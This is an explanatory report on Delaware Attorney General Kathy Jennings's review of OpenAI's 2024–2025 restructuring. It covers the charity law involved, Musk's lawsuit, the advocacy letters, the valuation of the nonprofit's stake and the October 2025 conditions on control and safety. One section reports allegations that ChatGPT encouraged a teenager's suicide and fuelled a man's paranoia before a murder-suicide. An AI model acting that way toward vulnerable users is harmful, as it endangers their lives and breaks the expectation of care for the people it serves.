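# Kathy Jennings's review of OpenAI's restructuring as Delaware Attorney General

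## Jennings, her legal authority and the first inquiry, up to spring 2025

Kathy Jennings, the Attorney General of Delaware, reviewed a plan by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, to change who controls it from October 2024 to October 2025. She could review the plan because the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI is a Delaware corporation. The review ended when she gave formal notice that she would not object to a revised plan, on conditions that covered nonprofit control and safety. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, ran a parallel review and worked with her. In November 2026 her office sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that comes before any lawsuit or finding of wrongdoing.

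Jennings made her career in criminal law. She grew up in Wilmington, worked for years as a prosecutor in the Delaware Department of Justice, helped convict a serial killer who murdered five women, and rose to State Prosecutor, according to the Washington Blade's *Del. AG Jennings seeks third term touting LGBTQ support, decline in crime*. She also spent time in private practice and as an administrator for New Castle County. She won election as Attorney General in 2018 and took office in 2019.

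### OpenAI's structure and the 2024 plan

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 because they were worried about Google. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to Jennings and Bonta from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, says the founders did not want a company answerable to shareholders to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) says Musk pledged $1 billion. Total donations were $130.5 million.

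That was far too little to pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit arm that could take money from investors. The nonprofit stayed in charge. According to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, its board controlled a small company, OpenAI GP LLC, which ran the for-profit entities below it. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Altman said in a 2022 text message that the arrangement "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". The message appears in *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2024), a court filing by Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI safety.

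Investors accepted this for a while, and Microsoft alone put in more than $13 billion. But when OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion in October 2024, it had to promise to become a public benefit corporation (PBC) within two years. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' financial interests. If OpenAI missed the deadline, the investors could claw back their money, according to a Financial Times report in the NZ Herald.

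OpenAI set out the details of its plan in December 2024. The new PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers, and would spend its wealth on charitable work in health care, education and science. OpenAI said this would create one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history, which was probably true. But it would also have left the nonprofit with no control over the development of AGI, which its founders had created it to influence. Not for Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit would be swapping its existing economic interest for shares of similar value, and that nobody had put a price on the control it was giving up. One person familiar with the talks told the Financial Times that this control alone could be worth billions of dollars.

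### What an attorney general can do about a charity

The owners of an ordinary company can sue directors who betray them, but a charity has no owners, and the people it exists to help are usually too many and too scattered to go to court. State law therefore relies on the attorney general instead. The legal scholar Brody traces this role to the English idea of the sovereign as father of the country, which gives every state attorney general the job of overseeing charitable trusts and the people who run them.

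Delaware follows the same rule for charitable corporations. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies Jennings as the representative of "all of humanity", an unusually large class of beneficiaries. OpenAI's founders chartered the nonprofit in Delaware, so Delaware law sets its directors' duties and the state's Attorney General enforces them. Her authority does not depend on where OpenAI has its offices (San Francisco) or where its users live.

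The leading case on how much Jennings could demand is one that an earlier Delaware attorney general lost. The F.M. Kirby Foundation, a family charity, held 80% of its assets in shares of one holding company, Alleghany, and federal tax law required it to sell most of them. In 1985 it swapped the shares for American Express stock that Alleghany owned. Fred Kirby was on both sides of the deal, as chairman of Alleghany and president of the foundation's board, and all four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock. The foundation hired no investment banker and did not look for another buyer. Charles Oberly, then Attorney General, joined a family lawsuit on behalf of the public to challenge the swap.

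The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the deal in *Oberly v. Kirby*. Justice Walsh (1991) agreed that it was a textbook conflict of interest but found it "fundamentally fair". Alleghany's bankers had wanted a discount and the foundation's lawyer a premium, and they had settled on the market price. Walsh also wrote that judges may not second-guess the wisdom of a charity's facially valid decisions, just as they may not with the business judgment of a company's board.

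Walsh qualified this point, which seemed to make it harder for Jennings to stop OpenAI. He wrote that people who run a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and that an act that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals is outside the corporation's powers. According to a footnote in the opinion that Not for Private Gain cites, this holds even if the directors who approved the deal had nothing personal to gain from it.

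Under *Oberly*, Jennings could make two arguments. She could argue that conflicted directors had struck an unfair bargain, in which case a good enough price would answer her. Or she could argue that giving up control threatened the charity's purpose, in which case the price would not matter much. OpenAI's critics preferred the second argument. OpenAI had an answer in court filings that Not for Private Gain quotes, where it said that its odd structure made it hard to attract investors and staff. A lab that cannot pay for computers will not have much influence on how AGI turns out. The central legal question, which *Oberly* does not settle, is whether this reasoning is a judgment about how to pursue the mission, which a court should respect, or an excuse for abandoning it.

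A court would measure any threat to the nonprofit's purpose against its own founding papers, so their exact wording matters. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* quotes a certificate with a fairly modest aim, "to provide for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", for the benefit of the public. Articles that OpenAI amended in 2020 give the purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A foundation that makes grants for AI research might satisfy the first purpose, but it is much harder to see how a grant-maker without control could satisfy the second.

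If the plan amounted to a change of purpose, a stricter rule applied. ProMarket, a publication on economics and regulation, explained that under the doctrine of cy pres, a charity may change its purpose only if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new one must stay reasonably close to the old. A Bloomberg Law commentary, *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), likewise argued that OpenAI probably did not meet the conditions for abandoning its purposes. OpenAI denied that it was changing its purpose.

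On any of these theories, Jennings would have had to persuade a judge. In *Oberly*, an attorney general joined a case in the Court of Chancery, Delaware's court for corporate disputes, to contest both a transaction and the directors' right to their seats, but the case gives the attorney general no veto. The court can hold an act void or remove a director for disloyalty. Still, OpenAI faced a two-year deadline from investors, and a lawsuit from the state could have used up much of that time.

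Under the 2024 plan, most of this leverage would have disappeared. Delaware's statute tells the directors of a PBC to balance the public benefit against "the pecuniary interests of [its] stockholders", but, as Encode stressed in its filing, it also provides that they owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. Stockholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the balance badly, but the public cannot. *Not for Private Gain* therefore concluded that the only people able to go to court over the balance would be those with a financial reason to favour profit. Even they would face a court inclined to defer to the board, since the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* advertises deference to loyal and careful directors as the state's approach. Jennings would have kept her authority over the nonprofit, but by then it would have been a wealthy shareholder that made grants.

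Bonta's authority overlapped with hers because OpenAI does business and holds its charitable assets in California. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that had written to him about OpenAI, quoted the state's Government Code, which gives his office "primary responsibility" for protecting the assets of charitable corporations. The California Department of Justice's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) is based on the same responsibility, under the state law on the supervision of charitable trustees and fundraisers. In practice, OpenAI had to satisfy both attorneys general, and either could take it to court.

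### The letter of October 2024

Jennings wrote to OpenAI's lawyers in response to news reports on 9 October 2024, about two and a half months before OpenAI published its plan. If the reports were true, she wrote, her office must be able to review the terms of any deal "prior to its consummation". She added that OpenAI's beneficiaries had an interest in charitable assets not passing to private interests "without due consideration". Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* made the letter public later that month.

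In a mildly worded letter, Jennings asked for information and a chance to review the deal before it closed. She did not call the plan unlawful. The letter's timing mattered more than its tone, because a transaction of this size is much easier to change before it closes than after.

OpenAI replied that it looked forward to continuing the discussion. Bret Taylor, who chaired the nonprofit's board, said that under any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist, receive "full value for its current stake" and be better able to pursue its mission. He made no promise about control. Axios noted that Delaware had a reputation for leaving companies and nonprofits alone.

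### The brief in Musk's lawsuit

Meanwhile, Musk was trying to stop the conversion himself. He had left OpenAI in 2018 and later founded a competitor, xAI. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Musk sued in August 2024, and by November the complaint contained twenty-six claims. It named Bonta as a defendant because he had not responded to efforts to bring him in as a plaintiff. Musk then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the conversion until trial.

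Two outsiders filed amicus briefs on that request. An amicus brief offers the court information or argument from someone who is not a party to the case. Encode filed the first on 27 December, in support of the injunction. It mainly argued that control over the development of AGI is itself a charitable asset, which the nonprofit should not sell at any price. Musk's side consented to the brief, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not.

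Two days later, Jennings filed a brief telling the court that Delaware was watching and investigating the conversion, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025). Deccan Herald's *Musk asks state AGs to auction off OpenAI stake in nonprofit* (2025), a Reuters report, also described a notice that her review was under way. Neither outlet reported that she asked the judge to grant or refuse the injunction. Around the same time, according to the NZ Herald, she said her office's job was to make sure the conversion served the public interest and to decide whether the price was fair.

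Jennings's brief took no side, but it could still help OpenAI. Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, thought it "should definitely undercut" a judge's willingness to issue an injunction. An injunction is an emergency measure, and it seems less urgent if the responsible official is already reviewing the matter. Musk's camp also saw the brief as a rebuke and feared that Delaware would rush the conversion through. They already resented Delaware because a judge there had recently rejected Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla.

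Musk's lawyers answered in early January. They welcomed the investigation but argued that Delaware had come too late, had already failed in its oversight, and could not protect the plaintiffs' own interests, as Mealey's reported in *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025). The last point is fair, because Jennings represents a charity's beneficiaries, and a rival company with an antitrust complaint is not one of them. The charge of lateness is weaker, since she had written to OpenAI in October, before Musk asked for the injunction and before OpenAI published its plan.

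The same month, Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, wrote to both attorneys general and asked them to make OpenAI auction the nonprofit's stake, so that competing bids would set its value. On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered about $97.4 billion for all of OpenAI's assets.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the briefs from Jennings and Encode, and let Musk respond to Jennings. In April, about a dozen former OpenAI employees also tried to file a brief. By then the injunction was no longer at issue and the judge was deciding which claims to dismiss. She refused their brief because it "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal questions before her. That order appears in *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger TFD, who suggested that the timing might explain why she treated the briefs differently. Law360's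 list of filings also includes a separate statement of interest from the federal government on the injunction.

### The ruling and its aftermath

At a hearing on 4 February the judge signalled that she would probably refuse the injunction, but added that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). She refused it on 4 March. To obtain it, Musk had to show that he would probably succeed at trial, that he faced irreparable harm without it, that the balance of fairness favoured him, and that it would serve the public interest. His claim that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust was the part relevant to Jennings's review.

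Musk failed on the first. Nobody disputed that he had given more than $44 million, but there was no gift agreement, only emails. In one, Altman proposed a nonprofit "for the good of the world" and Musk answered "Agree on all." The judge called the emails "highly suggestive", but also noted evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. She called the question of whether a trust existed a "toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. If one did exist, she thought that the other factors favoured Musk, and that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does "significant and irreparable harm". She offered a quick trial on that claim in autumn 2025. Her order does not mention Jennings's review, so it does not show whether the brief influenced her.

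Some observers took all this as an invitation for the attorneys general to act. In *Emergency pod*, a podcast episode recorded two days after the ruling, the host Rob Wiblin discussed it with Rose Chan Loui, whom Capitalisn't's *Profit or Purpose?* identifies as the founding director of a research centre on philanthropy. Chan Loui suspected the judge had written the order partly as a signal to Jennings and Bonta. If they ignored it, she said, a judge who believed an attorney general was holding back "for some political reason" could appoint a "special interest party" to argue the public's side instead.

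The first idea reads a lot into the order. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, another blog post, argued that the judge's remarks about the public interest all depend on the words "if a trust was indeed created", and that she discussed the subject because the legal test required it. The order's wording supports this. The judge did not propose a special interest party, and that idea assumes an attorney general who does not act, but Jennings had told the court that she was investigating. The suggestion is better understood as a reason for her to keep the review moving.

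The ruling did show how much easier her position was than Musk's. Musk had to prove that a handful of old emails had created a trust, while Jennings could start from the nonprofit's undisputed certificate of incorporation. Musk's separate claim of self-dealing by OpenAI's directors failed because he was not among those whom California law allows to bring one. The attorney general may sue and, if the attorney general is joined in the case, so may the charity, its members, directors and officers, or a "relator" (a private person whom the attorney general has authorised to sue).

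Musk had asked Bonta to make him a relator, but Bonta's office refused in April 2025. Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office did not see how Musk's action served the public interest of California. OpenAI's lawyers submitted the refusal to the judge on 15 April in the company's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Jennings's review was still open, and in May OpenAI gave up the plan to end nonprofit control.

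## The 2025 review: nonprofit control, the nonprofit's stake and child safety

In early spring 2025 OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control, and it was under more time pressure than before. In March it had completed a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Fortune reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to collect the full amount. A slow review alone could therefore hurt the company, and several groups were now writing to Jennings and Bonta to ask for much more than delay.

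### Letters and petitions

Public Citizen had been writing the longest, sending Bonta four letters in 2024 and a fifth to both attorneys general that December. It argued that the nonprofit controlled OpenAI only on paper, despite its legal duty to put the mission first. Its main example was from November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman and then took him back after nearly all of OpenAI's employees supported him. In the group's sixth letter, *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, sent in September 2025, co-president Robert Weissman described this as the for-profit "effectively firing the nonprofit board." Public Citizen wanted the attorneys general to dissolve the nonprofit and give its assets to independent charities.

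On 9 April a coalition of California nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta for a similar remedy. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) quotes the main demands. The coalition wanted Bonta to block the restructuring, value the charity's assets properly and distribute them to organisations "fully independent of OpenAI". It argued that a charitable trust covered everything the nonprofit owned, that OpenAI had failed to protect those assets, and that the nonprofit was violating its federal tax exemption. It modelled its request on what officials did in the 1990s when nonprofit health providers became for-profit companies.

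The coalition also disputed whether Delaware law should govern the case. If Bonta had accepted this view, Delaware's rules on directors' duties would have mattered less.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) went to both attorneys general on 17 April, with ten former OpenAI employees and three Nobel laureates among the signatories. They wanted to keep the nonprofit and keep it in charge, nearly the opposite of what Public Citizen wanted. They gave Jennings and Bonta thirteen questions to put to OpenAI, including why the safeguards that Altman praised to Congress in May 2023 had become obstacles by September 2024, which directors would receive shares, and who would own AGI if OpenAI built it. They also asked the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision, and to make sure the board had its own staff and budget.

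The signatories' legal case rested on *Oberly* and the threat to the charity's purpose. They compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. OpenAI argued that it needed a conventional structure to compete. The signatories answered that its duty to the public was the main reason to prefer it to its competitors, so giving up that duty to beat them made little sense. They also pointed to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, which commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to help that project instead. This is a good answer if such a project exists, but if every rival is worse, a nonprofit that keeps its principles and falls behind may not help anyone.

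Jennings does not seem to have publicly answered any of this at the time. When the Associated Press asked both offices about the restructuring in early May, California's said it was still reviewing the plan and talking to OpenAI, but Delaware's did not immediately respond, according to the AP article in Fortune (2025). Weissman's September letter lists the five earlier letters and does not mention a reply.

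### The change of plan in May

On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the for-profit arm after all. That arm would still become a PBC, and the nonprofit would own a large block of its shares. The Associated Press (2025) reported that Altman told employees the decision came "after hearing from civic leaders and having discussions with the offices" of the two attorneys general. In October the Delaware Department of Justice gave Jennings more credit, saying that OpenAI had changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

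There is decent evidence for this. In an official statement carried in MLex's *OpenAI says nonprofit to retain control of company* (2025), OpenAI credited "constructive dialogue" with the Delaware and California attorneys general's offices, and its lawyers wrote much the same to Bonta ten days later. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) reports that lawyers for the two states had argued that the public mission must survive the restructuring. But OpenAI had good reason to be polite about officials who still had to clear the deal.

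OpenAI also had other reasons to change course. A week earlier, a federal judge had allowed part of Musk's lawsuit to go to trial. In February, after Musk's bid, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain (2025) drew attention to that report in a follow-up letter to the attorneys general on 12 May. So OpenAI had been considering a way to keep the nonprofit in control for nearly three months, for reasons that had little to do with its mission to benefit humanity. Without the minutes of those meetings I can only guess, but "prompting" seems a fair word for what the two offices did, provided it doesn't imply that they were the only cause.

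Investors gave up little under the new plan. SoftBank had the right to take back $10 billion if the restructuring stalled, and its finance chief said that from its perspective "nothing has really changed". The journalist Garrison Lovely reported the remark in his newsletter Obsolete.

Not For Private Gain's follow-up letter explains why an investor might think so. The nonprofit would no longer manage the business directly, and a PBC director would have the same duty to balance the mission against stockholders' interests whether appointed by the nonprofit or by investors. The nonprofit could fire a director who favoured profit, but the replacement would have the same legal duty and might reach the same decision. The attorneys general would also lose power, because they could influence the business only through the powers the nonprofit's board still had.

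The group therefore asked Jennings and Bonta to require a clause in the PBC's certificate of incorporation that put the mission first. They also wanted either stronger management powers for the nonprofit or another independent means of enforcement. They thought the PBC's commitment to public benefit would have no real force without these measures. They knew of no reported case in which shareholders had enforced a Delaware PBC's mission since the state created the form more than a decade earlier.

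OpenAI's lawyers replied to the California petition on 15 May and clarified that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". It could also veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. The lawyers argued that because the nonprofit was keeping control, there was no conversion to block and no need to put a price on control. They said the health cases relied on a California statute about health facilities. They also said the charitable assets were mainly the nonprofit's equity interests, which nobody had diverted. According to the lawyers, OpenAI had moved other assets into the for-profit arm in 2019 in exchange for a stake based on an independent valuation.

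Some of this is persuasive, particularly the point about the health statute. But the lawyers also faulted the coalition for saying that OpenAI meant to end the nonprofit's control. As Lovely pointed out, that was publicly understood to be OpenAI's plan when the coalition wrote. The lawyers also accepted that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests, so they did not answer the main objection in Not For Private Gain. Jennings and Bonta addressed that objection in the October conditions, for decisions about safety and security.

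### What the nonprofit was owed

A charity may sell or exchange what it owns, but its directors have to protect its assets. If it gives up something worth $10 billion for $6 billion, the other $4 billion passes from the public to private investors. Jennings therefore had to treat the price as a matter of public concern, and she made fair financial treatment of OpenAI's nonprofit one of the three aims of her review.

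After May, the nonprofit was set to keep its power to choose directors, so the most valuable thing it was giving up was probably its right to profits above the caps. Luigi Zingales, an economist who signed the April letter, put the cap at 100 times the capital invested. At that level, an investor who had put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get the rest. OpenAI said that investors found the caps unfamiliar and that they made less sense in a world with many AGI companies. Lovely replied that the caps only matter if OpenAI does extraordinarily well, so investors who fought to remove them must have thought that this could happen. They may also have just wanted ordinary shares. Jennings had to judge the price of an asset that would probably be worth nothing but could be worth trillions of dollars.

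Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as her adviser and retained outside lawyers from Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman. Zeff (2025), in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI's restructuring plan*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report from late May that she wanted an independent evaluation of the nonprofit's equity. OpenAI and Microsoft already had their own banks.

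Moelis's conclusions are not public. Jennings's announcement in October names the firm but gives no valuation, range or method. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has no figures either. In it, Bonta relies on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, and on information that came from OpenAI. Presumably Moelis did not tell Jennings the price was outrageous, since she later cleared the deal. Outsiders cannot tell whether it thought the price generous or barely acceptable.

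Aguilar and Bracy (2026) wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that "no independent appraiser confirmed" that the nonprofit had received fair value, and warned that a court or another regulator could order OpenAI to hand over more shares. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations. Their first claim goes further than anyone outside the review can know, because Jennings hired an independent adviser that may have confirmed the value was fair. But neither she nor Bonta has published a valuation that would prove the claim wrong.

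The size of the stake, at least, is easy to check. It grew a good deal during 2025:

| Date | Stake | Valuation of OpenAI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, press reports | $30 billion | $157 billion to $340 billion | 9% to 19% |
| September 2025, announced plan | $100 billion | $500 billion | 20% |
| October 2025, final terms | $130 billion | $500 billion | 26% |

The final figures are consistent, since 26% of $500 billion is $130 billion. Microsoft's stake of about 27%, which Fortune put at around $135 billion, also implies a company worth $500 billion. Both stakes were calculated from the same valuation, so their agreement does not confirm it. Ebrahim (2026) cautioned that such figures were only estimates because OpenAI had no publicly traded shares. By September 2026 the nonprofit's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

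The nonprofit's stake grew in value partly because OpenAI's valuation rose and partly because the terms improved. At a $500 billion valuation, the share reported in January would have been worth about $44 billion to $96 billion, so the better terms added roughly $34 billion to $86 billion. It is unknown how much of this was due to Jennings and Moelis.

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. That requires growth of about 16.6% a year and would make the company worth $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers. The Information, which Lovely cited in a second Obsolete article, reported that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars at that valuation. The nonprofit's 26% stake, if undiluted, would be worth $1.3 trillion. Not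 For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) objected that such a deadline gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public.

Before the deal, the nonprofit reportedly held only about 2% of the equity, along with the right to profits above the caps. It gave up that right and its direct management of the business for roughly 24 more percentage points of equity, worth about $120 billion. This looks like a very good trade if OpenAI becomes a large and successful company and nothing more.

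The deal looks much worse for the nonprofit if OpenAI builds AGI and captures a lot of the value. Lovely used estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to describe a scenario in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that under the caps, while a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. Even if the caps had left it with only half, the difference would be more than $7 trillion, and about a one-in-sixty chance of such an outcome would cancel the $120 billion gain. That number is rough because it ignores the warrant and the long wait for the money, but it shows that whether the nonprofit gained depends heavily on the probability of an outcome that OpenAI's founders had thought worth planning for.

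Weissman proposed a different test in his September letter, sent the day after OpenAI announced the $100 billion stake. He said OpenAI should pay at least the difference between its value without the caps and its value with them. By that test, $100 billion was enough only if OpenAI would have been worth at least $400 billion with the caps. For the final $130 billion, the threshold is $370 billion. Weissman suspected that OpenAI's value with the caps was lower, because its valuation had risen from $86 billion to $500 billion in under two years and much of the rise seemed to depend on the new structure. He acknowledged that rapid sales growth and better technology also explained some of the rise. A bank could have estimated the value with the caps for Jennings, but her announcement does not include an estimate.

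Weissman cared even more about who would receive the money. He argued that if the for-profit controlled the nonprofit, the payment would in effect fund a corporate foundation, and almost no one else would hold OpenAI's business accountable. As evidence, he noted that Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation was essential, but by 2025 the company wanted federal law to override state rules, including any that California or Delaware might pass. Weissman asked the attorneys general to reject the plan or, failing that, to send the payment to independent charities.

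Jennings left both the shares and the power to appoint directors with the nonprofit. After the decision, Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory". But his remedy, dissolving the nonprofit, would have removed the one body through which the attorneys general could exercise authority over OpenAI's business, unless its successor also took over the controlling interest.

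### How the two offices worked together

Mat Marshall, Jennings's spokesperson, told the Inquirer that Delaware rarely intervened at the level of a corporate charter, and that when it did, the case usually involved a nonprofit hospital. Owen Lefkon, the state's director of fraud and consumer protection, took part in the talks with OpenAI, supported by the outside lawyers and Moelis.

Bonta's office handled the California petition and received OpenAI's written answer. The office also had a local interest that Jennings did not share, because OpenAI's headquarters and thousands of its jobs were in California. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had raised the possibility of leaving the state if the restructuring failed, although Altman later said he had told Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. California's memorandum includes a commitment to keep the headquarters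 there.

The Delaware and California offices negotiated the main questions together and ended up with closely matching terms in separate documents. Jennings called the partnership "critical". California's memorandum dates the formal notice of the transaction to 10 and 13 October, about two weeks before both offices cleared it, so they must have done most of the bargaining earlier. Their most visible joint act, in September, concerned ChatGPT's users.

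### The letter of September 2025

In the first week of September, Jennings and Bonta met OpenAI's legal team in Wilmington. On 5 September they wrote to the company's board that they had told the lawyers "in the strongest terms that safety is a non-negotiable priority", especially for children, according to a news report reposted by Awesome Capital, *States warn OpenAI of 'serious concerns' with chatbot* (2025).

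The attorneys general cited two cases. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had died by suicide in April after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him. The other was a murder-suicide in Connecticut, in which a 56-year-old man killed his mother and himself. The Wall Street Journal reported, in a story summarised by WJBC, that ChatGPT had fuelled his paranoia. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," the attorneys general wrote, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025).

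That was a strong conclusion to draw from a new lawsuit and press reports, before any court had examined what caused either death. But Jennings and Bonta were demanding that OpenAI "proactively and transparently ensure AI's safe deployment", not suing over the deaths. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required this and that their offices would enforce it.

The letter had legal force because it referred to the mission. A week earlier, 44 attorneys general had warned OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies about chatbots and children. Any of them could have treated the problem as a consumer protection issue, but Jennings and Bonta could also treat it as a question about a charity. OpenAI's founding documents listed the safe use of AI among its goals, so a product that harmed teenagers was evidence that the nonprofit might be failing at its purpose. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson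 and colleagues, 2025) notes that Jennings and Bonta also reminded the board in the letter that the recapitalization "is subject to review" to protect the nonprofit's mission and beneficiaries. Because OpenAI still needed the two officials to clear the deal, it could not easily tell them that child safety was a separate matter.

By late September, OpenAI had responded by offering parental controls and working on software to predict a user's age. It also agreed that teenagers and adults needed different standards of privacy and freedom. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reported that Bonta saw an incentive for the company beyond the safety of its users. On 27 October OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to people in a mental health crisis. The attorneys general announced their decisions the next day. Lovely thought that the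 safety measures and the private negotiations had helped to persuade them.

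## The October 2025 conditions and how they work

On 28 October 2025 Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection, and OpenAI completed its recapitalization the same day. The Statement is a formal notice that her office would not challenge the deal, subject to certain conditions. OpenAI did not need a licence from her, but she had the power to sue. No judge reviewed the terms, so OpenAI would not be in contempt of court if it broke one. Jennings did not say that the deal was the best the public could have got, or that it was better than the structure it replaced.

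In the Delaware Department of Justice announcement, Jennings explained why she accepted the restructuring. She described "a long and intensive negotiation" and said she was pleased that the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security". She also maintained the threat of a lawsuit, telling the Financial Times that week that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public." Not For Private Gain later quoted this remark.

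Others described the outcome in ways that are hard to reconcile. Governor Matt Meyer said it ensured that OpenAI "remains a non-profit", according to the Delaware Office of the Governor's *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025). In LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, CalMatters reported that OpenAI was restructuring "as a for-profit company". The title of Meyer's statement also refers to a settlement, though there was no lawsuit to settle.

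Meyer was right about the parent organisation, which is still a nonprofit with the same mission and is now called the OpenAI Foundation. But the business under it that makes ChatGPT has been for-profit since 2019. In October that business changed from a company with capped returns, whose agreements put the mission first, into a PBC with ordinary shares, whose directors must put the mission first only on some questions. This made the for-profit business much more like a normal company, but it didn't turn a nonprofit into a for-profit. Senator Chris Coons came closest to the legal position when he said that a nonprofit "remains in control of OpenAI" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

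### Control, mission and access

Jennings's announcement lists eight commitments. The Statement itself is longer, with at least nineteen numbered paragraphs, going by Not For Private Gain's citations.

Jennings can sue the nonprofit's directors if they neglect its mission. She can also sue OpenAI for breaking the conditions themselves, according to the litigator Tyler Whitmer in *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded a week after the deal. The nonprofit can hold the PBC to its contracts or fire its directors. Stockholders who own at least 2% of the PBC can sue on its behalf if its directors ignore the mission written into its certificate of incorporation. At a valuation of $500 billion, a 2% stake costs $10 billion, so this right to sue is of little use to the general public.

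The first commitment gives the nonprofit the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and the power to remove them. Under the 2024 plan, the nonprofit would have been an ordinary minority shareholder. Its power to remove directors is not exclusive, however. Not For Private Gain found that the PBC's certificate also lets stockholders, by a two-thirds vote, remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

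Other shareholders would find it hard to remove a director over the nonprofit's objection. The nonprofit holds about 26% of the shares, so they would need roughly nine-tenths of the rest, which is impossible without Microsoft. Even if they succeeded, the nonprofit would choose the replacement. But new share issues could dilute the nonprofit's stake, and directors may be a little more attentive to investors who can vote them out. If the nonprofit appoints directors who undermine the mission, or declines to remove them, Jennings could in principle take its board to court.

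The nonprofit's power comes from a special class of shares, Class N. According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, only the nonprofit's board can decide to give up these shares. While the nonprofit holds them, the PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create new shares that vote on directors.

The second commitment gives the PBC the same mission as the nonprofit and has it follow the principles in the OpenAI Charter. In 2024, OpenAI had not promised that the PBC would adopt the mission. The mission is now in the PBC's certificate, which gives large stockholders something to sue over, but the Charter is not in the certificate. That omission matters most for the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we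 got". The 80,000 Hours summary says that the promise "remains binding", which seems too strong. California's version only makes the PBC publish the Charter as a description of its principles. The two attorneys general are probably the only people who could enforce the promise, and they would first have to show that some rival qualified.

Another commitment gives the nonprofit access to the PBC's research, models, products and staff. Without this access, its directors would have to supervise a technical company using only what the company chose to tell them. Under California's memorandum, the PBC must provide this help for free, and the nonprofit's board decides how much is reasonable if the two sides disagree. The nonprofit could enforce this as a contract. If its directors never asked for help, Jennings could treat that as neglect.

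OpenAI also promised that within one year at least two of the nonprofit's directors would not sit on the PBC's board. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee is one of them, so OpenAI needed only one more. Only the attorneys general have a clear way to enforce the deadline.

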